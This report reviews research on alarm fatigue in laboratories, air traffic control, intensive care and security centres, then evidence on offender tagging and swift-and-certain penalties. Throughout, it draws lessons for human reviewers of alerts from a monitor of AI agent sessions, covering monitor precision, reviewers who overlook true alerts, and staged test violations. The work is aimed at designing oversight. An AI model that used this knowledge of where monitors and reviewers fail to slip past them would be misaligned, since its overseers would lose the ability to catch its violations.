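The Chicago and Syracuse records show which alerts went unanswered, but seldom why. An officer may ignore an alert because months of false ones have worn him down, because he is busy, or because he judges, perhaps correctly, that this one is probably false too. The cause matters because extra staff would help a busy officer but wouldn't persuade one who thinks the alert is false. In a laboratory, researchers can vary the workload and the share of true alarms separately.

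### Responding to a share of the alarms

When people stop responding to an alarm that has often been false, psychologists call it the "cry-wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

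Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true. A student who ignores them all makes 75 correct decisions, while one who answers 25 at random makes about 62. But the second student catches about six real emergencies that the first misses. If missing an emergency is more than three times as bad as answering a false alarm, the best strategy is to answer every alarm.

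### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

An alarm also influences people when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students sorted items in a simulated production plant with help from a warning indicator. They only partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system consists of compliance, which means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance, which means not acting when it stays silent.

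A probation officer who ignores tag alerts has low compliance. An officer who never phones an offender because the offender's tag has sent no alerts has high reliance, which is a mistake if the tag often misses violations.

Several later experiments tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use unreliable aids, describes one in which Dixon and colleagues gave people an aid that was right 60% of the time. People relied on its silence less when all its errors were misses. When all its errors were false alarms, they complied with its alarms less and also relied on its silence less, and they did worse at their other task than people who had no aid.

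People may lose trust in a system's silence more easily than in its alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler also covers, compliance without checking fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by the same amount when its accuracy dropped from 98% to 93%. But people can only react to misses they know about. An officer seldom hears about a violation that a tag failed to detect, so he may go on trusting its silence for years.

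### How reliable an aid must be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies to find out when an imperfect aid is better than none. As Schuler recounts, people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in performance, so the exact threshold probably depends on the task.

Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies found a similar figure for a different choice, whether to act on an alarm immediately or check it first. People mostly acted immediately when more than about 70% of alarms were true, and mostly checked first below that. The 70% figure is rough because only three of the studies had data on how often people checked alarms.

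Wickens and Dixon's 70% counts all of an aid's correct verdicts, including the times it was rightly silent, so it isn't a minimum precision for a monitor of tags or AI agents. By this measure, the monitor at the invented company described earlier is right about 99% of the time, even though over 99% of its alerts are false. The threshold also comes from tasks that people could do unaided. No company could have people read 100,000 agent sessions a day, so even a poor monitor might be better than none.

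### What changes when people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the experiments that best separate the causes of non-response. In them, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant where an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The students could send each container back for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. They lost as many points for missing a faulty container as for reworking a good one. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the group, and the students knew the figure.

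The alarm worked the same way in all four experiments. The researchers changed only whether students could check an alarm, how long a check took and how much other work the students had.

| Could students check an alarm? | Other tasks | Students in all groups | What happened when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One | 56 | By the second half, students ignored about 84% of alarms |
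| Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | 80 | Students checked most alarms, and nobody ignored over 90% |
| Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | 60 | Checking was still the most common response |
| Yes, as in the 8-second version | Two | 60 | Students ignored most alarms |

Students who couldn't check an alarm had a good reason to ignore it if it was usually false, because ignoring it earned them more points. When checking became possible, they almost stopped ignoring alarms, although just as many were false. Fatigue can't easily explain this. Students who could check also ignored fewer alarms in the second half of the session than in the first, whereas fatigue should have made them ignore more.

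Students given another task again ignored alarms at the lowest precision, even though they could still check them. This is good evidence that a lack of time can by itself cause people not to respond. But when 30% of alarms were true, the busy students still checked most of them.

The experiments can't show what happens after months of false alarms, since the scored part lasted less than half an hour. True alarms were also much more common than in real monitoring. Even in the group with the fewest true alarms, a student got one about every three minutes, while a reviewer at the invented company would get one about every nine hours of work.

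### Air traffic controllers

Professionals can behave much like the students who were able to check. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts issued to working American controllers, warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

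Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert arrived. The paper concludes that there was no cry-wolf effect.

Controllers can judge an alert from the radar screen in front of them, while a probation officer who gets a tamper alert at 3am may have to drive to the wearer's home. The controllers' alerts were also unusually accurate, and more than half were true. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of such conflict alerts were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. Good results for the conflict alerts don't show that controllers respond equally well to the altitude warnings.

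### Alarms in intensive care

The term "alarm fatigue" is most familiar in hospitals, where alarms are far less accurate. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most only showed text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, about one every eight minutes at each bed.

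Specially trained nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in most of the leads, so the monitor kept missing heartbeats, although one chest lead had a usable signal. Better software could have used that lead to prevent thousands of false alarms without anyone having to ignore a real one.

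Many true alarms didn't matter either. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. One patient, whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, accounted for 334 of them. Of the remaining 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 alarms came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who had learned from experience that such alarms were harmless would have been right nearly every time, but wrong about the most serious ones.

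Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not responses, so their figures can't show that nurses became fatigued. They mention a 2010 death at another hospital, where no one on the unit remembered hearing several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. That is plausible, because staff who had dismissed the alarms as false would at least have noticed them, but staff may also have forgotten the alarms or been reluctant to admit hearing them.

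The evidence that more alarms cause more fatigue is thin. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly the two are related and don't agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital in 2024 and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. One would expect some difference if exposure wears nurses down, but the survey was small, and the most fatigued nurses may have cut their hours or left.

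Nurses also run out of time. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that several patients' alarms can sound at once, forcing a nurse to choose which to answer first. In a log, an alarm that had to wait looks the same as one that a tired nurse failed to notice.

### Analysts in security centres

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computers for attacks, probably do the work most similar to reviewing alerts about AI agents. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people from these centres and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not.

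In the interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms from what they called benign triggers. A benign trigger is a correct alarm that nobody needs to act on, such as a report of outdated software that the company has decided to keep. A tamper alert from a builder who has damaged his strap at work is similar. Analysts put most of their unnecessary alarms in this category. An earlier study found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem, perhaps because they were not counting benign triggers.

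Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives even a well-rested analyst a reason to dismiss a doubtful alert quickly.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe a failure in 2013 at the American retailer Target, where a new tool detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Security centres commonly do this because they fear that an automatic response to a false alarm will disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore make people both slower to respond and unwilling to let software respond for them.

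Newer studies have measured the problem more directly. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. A survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites a measurement from a large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The least accurate alarm in the chemical-plant experiments was right a thousand times as often as that.

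Analysts can make mistakes even without such a flood. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, or about one error each. But only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause, and experienced or confident analysts did not give better explanations.

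The same could happen at any agency or company that asks reviewers to record why they closed an alert. Their verdicts may be fairly accurate while their reasons are mostly wrong, and a manager who uses those reasons to decide what to repair could fix the wrong thing.

### What remedies do to missed events

A remedy that halves the number of alarms is an improvement only if people don't miss more of the events that matter. The evidence on missed events is much weaker than the evidence on the number of alarms.

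**Delaying alarms.** Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some alarms. In their records from the cardiac unit, 91% of the 6,196 alarms for a particular change in the heart's electrical signal lasted no more than a minute. Doctors look for a change of at least a minute before diagnosing a temporary shortage of blood to the heart, so a one-minute delay could have removed most of these alarms at little risk. A 30-second delay for ventricular tachycardia would be harder to defend. It would have silenced 156 of the 168 true alarms, but nurses would have learned of the 12 life-threatening episodes half a minute later. These calculations are based on recorded alarms, so they can't show whether nurses would respond better to the ones that remained.

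A graded alarm indicates how likely it is to be true. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which a four-level alarm improved results only when students' other task was difficult. The experiment had just six participants, though they completed about 8,000 trials. In a 2017 radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, a graded alarm changed how readily people reported enemy submarines, much as moving a monitor's threshold would, but did not make them better at distinguishing the submarines from other objects.

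**Telling people the odds.** In studies that Schuler reviews, people used an aid more appropriately when they knew what share of its alarms was true, but not when they knew what share of real events it detected. When 48 doctors worked out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease, they were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. A reviewer might therefore do better with "2 of the last 200 alerts like this were real" than with "95% detection rate". But an accurate count could also persuade reviewers to ignore alerts, so counts are most useful for telling a group of alerts where 1 in 5 is real from a group where 1 in 500 is.

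**Giving people a way to check alarms** has the strongest experimental support. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check in eight seconds responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% of the alarms were true. But they got less of their other work done. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 chemical orders when they could check, compared with 75 when they couldn't. The planned tool that gives probation officers direct access to tagging data is a similar remedy. A less demanding option is to show the software's confidence level, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) has tested its version only in simulation, and a trial with 40 people is still planned.

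**AI triage.** Software can also review alerts before people do. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a team of AI agents that share an analyst's work and must support their verdicts with evidence they have looked up. It also cites an earlier system, trained on analysts' past decisions, that closed harmless alerts and passed on serious ones. That system substantially reduced analysts' work and missed few real threats.

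The low miss rate is encouraging, but it depends on who decided which threats were real. If threats were labeled using analysts' past verdicts, an attack that both the analyst and the software dismissed doesn't count as missed. Software that imitates the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested would also learn from verdicts that were wrong about one time in six. Triage software can also clear the queue without making anyone safer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* counts alerts that get no decision separately from wrong decisions, and the software could eliminate the first kind of failure by making more wrong decisions.

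A manager can test reviewers by mixing staged violations into the alert queue and counting how many they catch. Suppose the invented company adds 50 a day to its usual 1,009 alerts. The share of alerts that deserve a response rises from under 1% to nearly 6%, and if reviewers behave like the students in the laboratory, they should take each alert more seriously. Reviewing the staged alerts would take about four hours a day. They would have to resemble real ones closely, because reviewers who learned to recognise them would score better on the tests than on real violations.

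Test alarms could also help identify fatigue. If reviewers catch fewer staged violations when the queue is long, they probably lack time. If they catch fewer at the end of a shift than at the start, when the queue is just as long and the share of true alerts is the same, they are probably tired. In that case, a manager should try shorter shifts before buying a better monitor.

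## Studies of whether tagging reduces offending

Reviewers' overload matters less if wearers behave well because they think someone is watching. To find out whether they do, researchers compare how often tagged and untagged people commit new crimes. The result depends heavily on what the untagged people got instead of a tag.

### Tagging compared with what?

Suppose a judge tags a man instead of sending him to prison. He keeps his flat and perhaps his job, sees his family, and doesn't spend his days with other criminals. If he commits fewer crimes over the next few years, the tag itself may have contributed little. If the judge instead adds a tag to a community sentence he would have served anyway, much less else in his life changes, so a fall in offending is better evidence of the monitoring's effect.

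A few studies compare tagging with release without a tag. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) describes one from the US state of Georgia, where tagged violent offenders reoffended about as often as untagged ones. The tags may still have reduced reoffending, because officials probably kept the most dangerous people under supervision.

Belur, Thornton and colleagues (2020) made the main attempt to combine the evidence in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*. They gathered 34 studies and pooled the 18 with enough data. On average, tagging reduced reoffending, but results varied so much between studies that the overall finding depended on the measure. The reduction was statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance alone, in studies of how soon people reoffended, but not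 in studies of what share of them did. Brunton-Smith (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, notes that only four of the 18 studies individually found a significant decrease, and two found a significant increase.

*Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) lists several of the pooled results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours tagging. The last column of the table converts each one into a reoffending rate for tagged people, assuming that 40% of similar untagged people would reoffend.

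| Studies pooled | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Tagged people who would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag instead of prison after conviction | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.85 | 32% |
| Tag before sentencing | 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.48 | 43% |
| Tag after release from prison | 1.46 | 0.83 to 2.56 | 31% |
| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66 to 3.49 | 22% |
| "High-risk" offenders | 1.03 | 0.54 to 2.10 | 39% |

Only the results for sex offenders and for tagging instead of prison are statistically significant. The estimated benefit is slightly larger for tagging after prison than for tagging instead of it, but much less certain, so the lack of a significant result does not show that tagging after prison is ineffective.

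Belur and colleagues also found a significant reduction in Europe. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017) describes a second review, which covered 11 studies of home confinement from countries including France, Sweden and the United States. European studies again showed larger falls in reconviction than North American ones. This may be partly because of what tagging was compared with. Di Tella and Schargrodsky point out that American courts often tag people who would otherwise have had lighter supervision, so studies of those people can't show the effect of tagging someone instead of imprisoning them.

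The reviewers collected many ideas about how tags might reduce offending. A tag could make offending riskier or harder to hide, remind wearers of their conditions, or keep them away from certain people and places. It could also let them keep a job, stay with their families and attend treatment. Several of these ideas apply only if the wearer would otherwise have been in prison, and the original studies contained too little information to test the ideas statistically.

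### Judges who disagree about prison

Judges tend to tag people they expect to behave, so a simple comparison of tagged people with prisoners will usually make tagging look more effective than it is. Judges may also notice things that researchers' data don't record, such as how remorseful a defendant seems (Cato Institute research brief, 2021).

Di Tella and Schargrodsky avoided this problem by studying the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. When police there detained someone, the case went to the judge on duty that day, and a lottery set the duty rota. Some judges often ordered tags and others never did. The judges were mostly deciding where people should await trial, and they had little information about each case, so their ideology could greatly affect the decision.

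Suppose one judge tags 20 of 100 detainees and sends the rest to prison, while another sends all 100 to prison. Because a lottery assigns detainees to judges, the two groups should be similar. If police later rearrest 22 people from the first group and 25 from the second, tagging 20 people seems to have prevented three rearrests, or 15 for every 100 people tagged.

After correcting for the judges' choices, Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that tagging reduced rearrest by 11 to 16 percentage points, around half the usual rate. The raw gap was smaller, at 9 points. An earlier working paper with the same title (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2009) gave rearrest rates of 22% after prison and 13% after tagging. This is some evidence that tagging did not look effective merely because judges had chosen safer people for it, although the raw and corrected figures don't describe quite the same group.

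The method assumes that the judge affects later offending only through the choice between tag and prison. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, judges who preferred tags also treated the people they sent to prison differently.

An Australian study, *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (2019), used the near-random assignment of judges in the same way. People who served their sentence on a tag were 16 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years than they would have been after prison. For those under 30 the drop was 43 points, and sizeable reductions lasted for eight years. A drop of 43 points is possible only if at least 43% of the under-30s would have reoffended after prison. Prison may well harm young people most, but estimates of this kind are often imprecise, especially for part of a sample, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

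These studies have strong designs, but we can learn little from them about monitoring. The Argentine study counted rearrests after people had left prison or finished their time on the tag, when neither group was being monitored. Tagged people also received no job training, drug treatment or other programme as part of the scheme. Human rights organisations had denounced the province's prisons as excessively cruel, and the most likely explanation for the result is that prison made people more likely to offend. An AI agent has no equivalent of a job or family to lose in prison, so the relevant studies for AI monitoring are those in which both groups stay in the community.

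### Adding a tag to supervision

In 2010, Bales and colleagues compared people on tags in Florida with people under other forms of community supervision. Their main result, as reported by Brunton-Smith (2025), was that people on tags were about 31% less likely to fail their supervision. If 30 in 100 would have failed without a tag, roughly 21 would fail with one.

A Swiss trial by Killias and colleagues randomly assigned about 240 offenders to tagging or community service. Reoffending was about 10 percentage points lower in the tagged group. Because assignment was random, judges' choices of whom to tag can't explain the difference, but it was not statistically significant and could be due to chance in a trial this small.

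England and Wales now have much larger studies. The Ministry of Justice published the first four results below in 2025 and the last in 2026. All come from matching, which pairs tagged people with untagged people who have similar criminal records and other characteristics.

| Tag | Outcome | With tag | Without tag | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew tag on a community order | Reoffended within a year | 40% | 51% | Yes |
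| Curfew tag on a suspended sentence | Reoffended within a year | 32% | 40% | Yes |
| GPS tag after prison for theft or robbery | Reoffended within a year | 26% | 33% | Yes |
| Alcohol tag after prison | Returned to prison during the order | 42% | about 44% | No |
| Tag after prison for risk of domestic abuse | Had a recorded domestic violence incident during monitoring | 44% | 40% | No |

The curfew results are based on 16,113 tagged people whose sentences began between April 2016 and March 2017. The GPS result is based on 500 tagged men and 1,208 others.

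The alcohol result in *Alcohol Monitoring on Licence* (Youle, Rolls and Foster, 2025) is a weak test of the tag because the outcome was recall to prison, and very few recalls were related to breaking the alcohol condition. Four in five wearers never violated that condition. If probation officers were recalling people for other reasons, even a tag that greatly reduced drinking might not have changed the recall rate much.

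### Did judges choose safer people?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the curfew results is that the people tagged were already less likely to reoffend. Offenders need a home to serve a curfew in, and a judge may decide against a tag if someone else living there refuses to cooperate, so the tagged group may contain fewer people with chaotic lives. Brunton-Smith matched people on 51 characteristics, including age, offence and previous convictions, and in the companion report also used official assessments of housing, drug use and other problems where they existed. The results held up, but these assessments covered only some offenders, mostly those with longer records.

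The monthly figures allow another rough check. People on community orders wore the tag for a median of 81 days. The tagged group committed 43% fewer offences than the comparison group in the first three months, and 21% fewer in months seven to twelve, when most of the tags had presumably come off.

If the later gap arose entirely because judges tagged safer people, and that bias was the same from the start, the tagged group still committed about 28% fewer offences in the first three months than the bias alone would predict. The bias could be larger than the later gap suggests, because people in the comparison group who reoffended early may have been in prison by the later months, which would narrow the gap. But selection could explain the whole pattern only if its effect faded at about the time the tags came off.

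The GPS study handles this problem better because nobody had to judge whether a particular man would do well on a tag. Eligible prisoners were tagged automatically if they went to live in one of 19 police force areas, and the comparison group were similar prisoners released elsewhere. However, the areas were not chosen at random. The analysts also excluded anyone whose monitoring began more than 14 days after release, a delay often caused by having no fixed address. If similar men stayed in the comparison group, the tag would look more effective than it was.

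The GPS study also casts doubt on a promising result from curfew tagging. People on community orders with a curfew tag completed about two-thirds of the other requirements of their sentence, such as unpaid work, while untagged people completed about half. Tagged people also received fewer warning letters. But a curfew tag can't detect whether someone has turned up for unpaid work. Perhaps wearers felt more closely supervised in general, or perhaps judges had tagged the more cooperative people. In the GPS study, where geography determined who got a tag, wearers complied with probation no better than anyone else, which makes the second explanation more likely.

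### Did the curfew keep them indoors?

Everyone with a curfew tag in Brunton-Smith's studies was also under a curfew, so the results cannot show how much of any effect came from the tag rather than the curfew. A curfew could reduce offending by itself, since someone who stays at home from 7pm to 7am can't burgle a house at midnight.

Two early randomised trials isolated the effect of the tag by comparing curfews with and without one. Neither found a significant difference in reoffending. This is the most direct evidence that the curfew matters more than the monitoring. However, the trials involved low-risk offenders, who would have committed few crimes anyway, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

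The GPS study suggests that a curfew can't be the whole explanation. The tags recorded where the men went, but the men were mostly free to go where they liked, and reoffending was still seven percentage points lower. Some of them had a home curfew after early release, but the analysis allowed for this.

A curfew is also an unusual form of incapacitation, because it prevents a midnight burglary only if the wearer chooses to stay in. The curfew works through deterrence if he stays in because he expects the tag to record a breach, and the tag adds nothing if he would have obeyed anyway. Comparing offences committed inside and outside curfew hours would show how much the restriction mattered, but not why people obeyed it.

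### Did tags help police catch offenders?

Easier detection can raise or lower recorded offending. If tags help police solve crimes, a larger share of tagged people's offences will be recorded, and a study will underestimate how much the tag reduced crime. But if tagged people are caught early and locked up, they will have less time to commit further offences.

There are signs of the first effect. The College of Policing reports that tagging significantly reduced reoffending in studies that counted reconvictions or returns to prison, but not in those that counted rearrests or parole violations. The number of violations recorded depends heavily on how closely people are watched. In a 2024 American study by Bouffard and Butler, people on probation with GPS tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision than people without tags. The tagged group may have behaved worse,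 but they also had more rules to follow and wore a device that reported violations.

Returning more tagged men to custody can't explain much of the GPS result in England and Wales, because about 62% of both the tagged men and the comparison group were recalled to prison within a year.

The project also led to few prosecutions. Software compared the locations of reported thefts, burglaries and robberies with the wearers' movements, and staff alerted police if a wearer had been within 100 metres of a crime at around the time it happened. Police submitted details of 1.2 million crimes between April 2021 and December 2024. Sinclair and McAlonan report that these produced 31,963 alerts, 237 charges or summonses and 163 convictions. An unknown share of the prosecutions involved suspects who were not in the project. If each alert took 20 minutes, the evaluation's rough figure, police spent about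 45 hours for each charge or summons.

The alerts may have been more useful for ruling people out. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that police made about 16,000 fewer arrests because location data let them dismiss suspects earlier. That seems too high, since it would mean nearly five avoided arrests for each of the roughly 3,360 completed orders. The estimate comes from comparing police areas whose arrest trends already differed somewhat before the project, so other changes could account for much of the difference.

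### What is left for deterrence

If selection, curfews and extra arrests don't fully explain the drop, deterrence may well explain the rest. There is some direct evidence for this from Florida, where 54% of the tagged offenders surveyed said they wanted to follow the rules because they felt watched.

Alerts could deter wearers even though less than 1% of alerts led to a charge. Most alerts probably concerned wearers who had innocently been near a crime, so a burglar's chance of being charged for his own burglary could be far higher than 1%. Wearers also had no access to the project's statistics, but they knew that a device on their leg was recording where they went.

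Wearers' accounts suggest that a tag could also work by reminding them of the rules or giving them an excuse to refuse an invitation. None of the evaluations separates these effects from fear of a penalty. That fear should fade if wearers learn that breaches have no consequences. Brunton-Smith suggests that the effect on suspended sentences may have weakened while people still wore the tag. But this is weak evidence that wearers learned anything, because the same report places the largest difference in the first two months in one passage and in the first five in another.

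GPS tagging also took a lot of staff time. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that the tags prevented about 1,200 offences and required 140,000 hours of work by prison and probation staff, most of it spent checking location data. That is nearly 120 hours per offence prevented. Much of the checking could stop without losing any of the benefit if the men were responding mainly to the tag itself, but not if they were responding to probation officers who asked where they had been.

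### When the tag comes off

The companion report on curfew tags looks separately at the period of monitoring, the whole sentence and the year after it ended.

| Sentence | Period | Reconvicted, with tag | Reconvicted, without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community order | First 83 days, the median time on the tag | 17% | 22% |
| Community order | Whole order | 24% | 31% |
| Community order | Year after the order | 39% | 38% |
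| Suspended sentence | First 140 days, the median time on the tag | 15% | 18% |
| Suspended sentence | Whole order | 24% | 27% |
| Suspended sentence | Year after the order | 30% | 33% |

The benefit for people on community orders had disappeared by the year after the sentence. Some offending may have been postponed, but the rise of one percentage point afterwards was much smaller than the fall of seven points during the order, so most of the benefit was probably real. Tagged people on suspended sentences still had an offending rate about three points lower, either because their behaviour had changed lastingly or because they were less likely to offend to begin with.

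Both comparisons for the following year may be slightly biased against tagging. More of the untagged group had reoffended during the sentence, so more of them may have spent part of the next year in prison, unable to offend.

Lapham and colleagues' 2007 randomised trial of tags for drink-drivers also found a significant but short-lived reduction in offences. The benefit in Australia lasted eight years, but the people tagged there had avoided prison, and that advantage does not end when the tag comes off. Where the alternative was ordinary supervision, most of the benefit lasted only about as long as the monitoring or the sentence it was part of.

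### People who are determined to offend

Offenders could respond very differently to tagging even if the average reduction is seven or eleven percentage points. A tag might deter an opportunistic thief but not a man who has decided to attack his former partner whatever the consequences for himself.

The pooled result for "high-risk" offenders, an odds ratio of 1.03, is at most weak evidence for this, because the interval around it includes both a large benefit and a large harm, and the studies defined high risk differently. High-risk offenders are also not necessarily determined ones. Someone who steals every week to buy drugs is very likely to reoffend, but he may give up on a particular theft if he thinks the tag will show he was there.

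The results by type of crime are mixed. Bales and colleagues found that tagging had less effect on violent offenders than on sex, drug and property offenders. But in New Zealand, Hawkes and colleagues found in 2023 that men with GPS tags after prison had about half the odds of violent reoffending over two years, compared with similar men whom officials monitored in other ways. Brunton-Smith found the largest drop during monitoring among people on community orders for robbery, at 12 percentage points, but the group had only 212 people and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. The pooled benefit for sex offenders is large, but an earlier version of the review based its result for them on only three studies.

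The closest thing to a test on determined offenders is the English and Welsh scheme for tagging prison leavers at risk of committing domestic abuse. *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence* (Foster and Youle, 2026) compared 225 tagged people with 225 similar people who had no such tag. During the monitoring period, police intelligence recorded at least one incident of domestic violence for 98 of the tagged group and 89 of the others, but the tagged group had fewer incidents in total (173 against 195).

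The difference in the share of people with an incident could plausibly range from a 5-point reduction to a 13-point increase, so a modest benefit is still possible, but one as large as the 7-point fall among thieves and robbers looks unlikely. The tag may also have led victims or officials to report a larger share of incidents, which would hide some of the benefit. Foster and Youle describe the method as experimental and plan a fuller evaluation, since the data left out emotional abuse and coercive control.

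Probation staff said that some people would remain a risk with or without a tag, and that tagging was poorly suited to psychological abuse and online harassment. A location tag can't detect a threatening message sent from home, so the wearer has no reason to expect the tag to reveal it.

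## Trials of swift and certain penalties

In England, a tag wearer who breaks curfew may hear nothing for a day or more, and sometimes nothing at all. In 2004 a court in Hawaii took the opposite approach with people serving sentences in the community, jailing them for a few days after every violation, usually within the week. This programme and its imitators used drug and alcohol tests instead of ankle tags, but they show what can happen when officials respond to nearly every alert.

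### Certainty, swiftness and severity

Deterrence theory goes back to the Enlightenment philosophers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The criminologist Nagin sets out its three variables in *Deterrence*. Certainty is the probability that a crime leads to a penalty, severity is how unpleasant the penalty is, and swiftness is how soon it follows the crime.

In the simplest economic model, a person breaks a rule if

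benefit > probability of punishment × severity

Suppose a man on curfew would accept up to two days in jail for a night out. He goes out if he faces a 10% chance of ten days in jail, because the expected penalty is one day. If the chance is 50%, the expected penalty is five days, so he stays in. Swiftness matters if he cares less about distant penalties. If each month of delay halves the weight he gives to a penalty, ten days in jail two months from now count as two and a half days today.

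Nagin's review suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The model treats the two as interchangeable, so a 10% chance of 50 days should deter him as much as a 50% chance of ten. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third, but their arrest rate was only about 20% lower than that of similar people with one serious conviction. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, however, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

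Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people most, and that adding years to an already long sentence does little more to deter them. One likely reason is that people can lose their job or their family's respect when they are arrested, whatever the court decides later. This may be less true of a tagged offender, whose family and employer often already know about the conviction.

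The evidence on swiftness is much weaker. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin says researchers have given it far less attention, partly because it is hard to measure, and that even the theory is ambiguous. People would rather pay a fine later, but they may sensibly want to get a week in jail over with. A good test would give two groups the same penalty with the same certainty, one after three days and the other after three months. The trials below changed swiftness and certainty together, so they can't separate their effects.

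### HOPE in Hawaii

Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) for people on probation, many of whom used methamphetamine. According to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009), probation officers before HOPE usually needed several hours to report a violation to the court, so they left many unreported. When a judge finally acted, the penalty could be months or years in prison.

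Under HOPE, a judge warned each probationer in open court that every violation would have a consequence. Probationers then called a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. According to Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*, officers immediately arrested anyone who failed a morning test. Most hearings took place within 72 hours and lasted about seven minutes, and the usual penalty was a few days in jail.

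The court could keep this up only if violations were fairly rare. Suppose it can hear ten cases a week. If ten probationers violate their conditions in a week, all of them face a penalty. If 50 do, each has only a 20% chance of a penalty, so more people may risk a violation. Hawken and Kleiman describe high violation rates as self-reinforcing for this reason. HOPE avoided the problem by starting with about 35 people and growing to 1,500 over four years. It also replaced the long violation report with a two-page form.

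The main trial began in October 2007. According to Pew, probation officers picked out people at high risk of failing probation, and a computer randomly assigned 330 of the 493 eligible to HOPE and the other 163 to ordinary probation. Over the next year, 13% of the HOPE group's drug tests were positive, compared with 46% of the other group's. The real difference in drug use may have been larger, because HOPE's tests were random and about six times as frequent, while ordinary probationers usually knew the date in advance and could prepare.

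One judge jailed people for an average of six weeks after a first violation, compared with one week for the other judges, but the longer stays did not seem to reduce violations. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the court did not randomise the length of stay.

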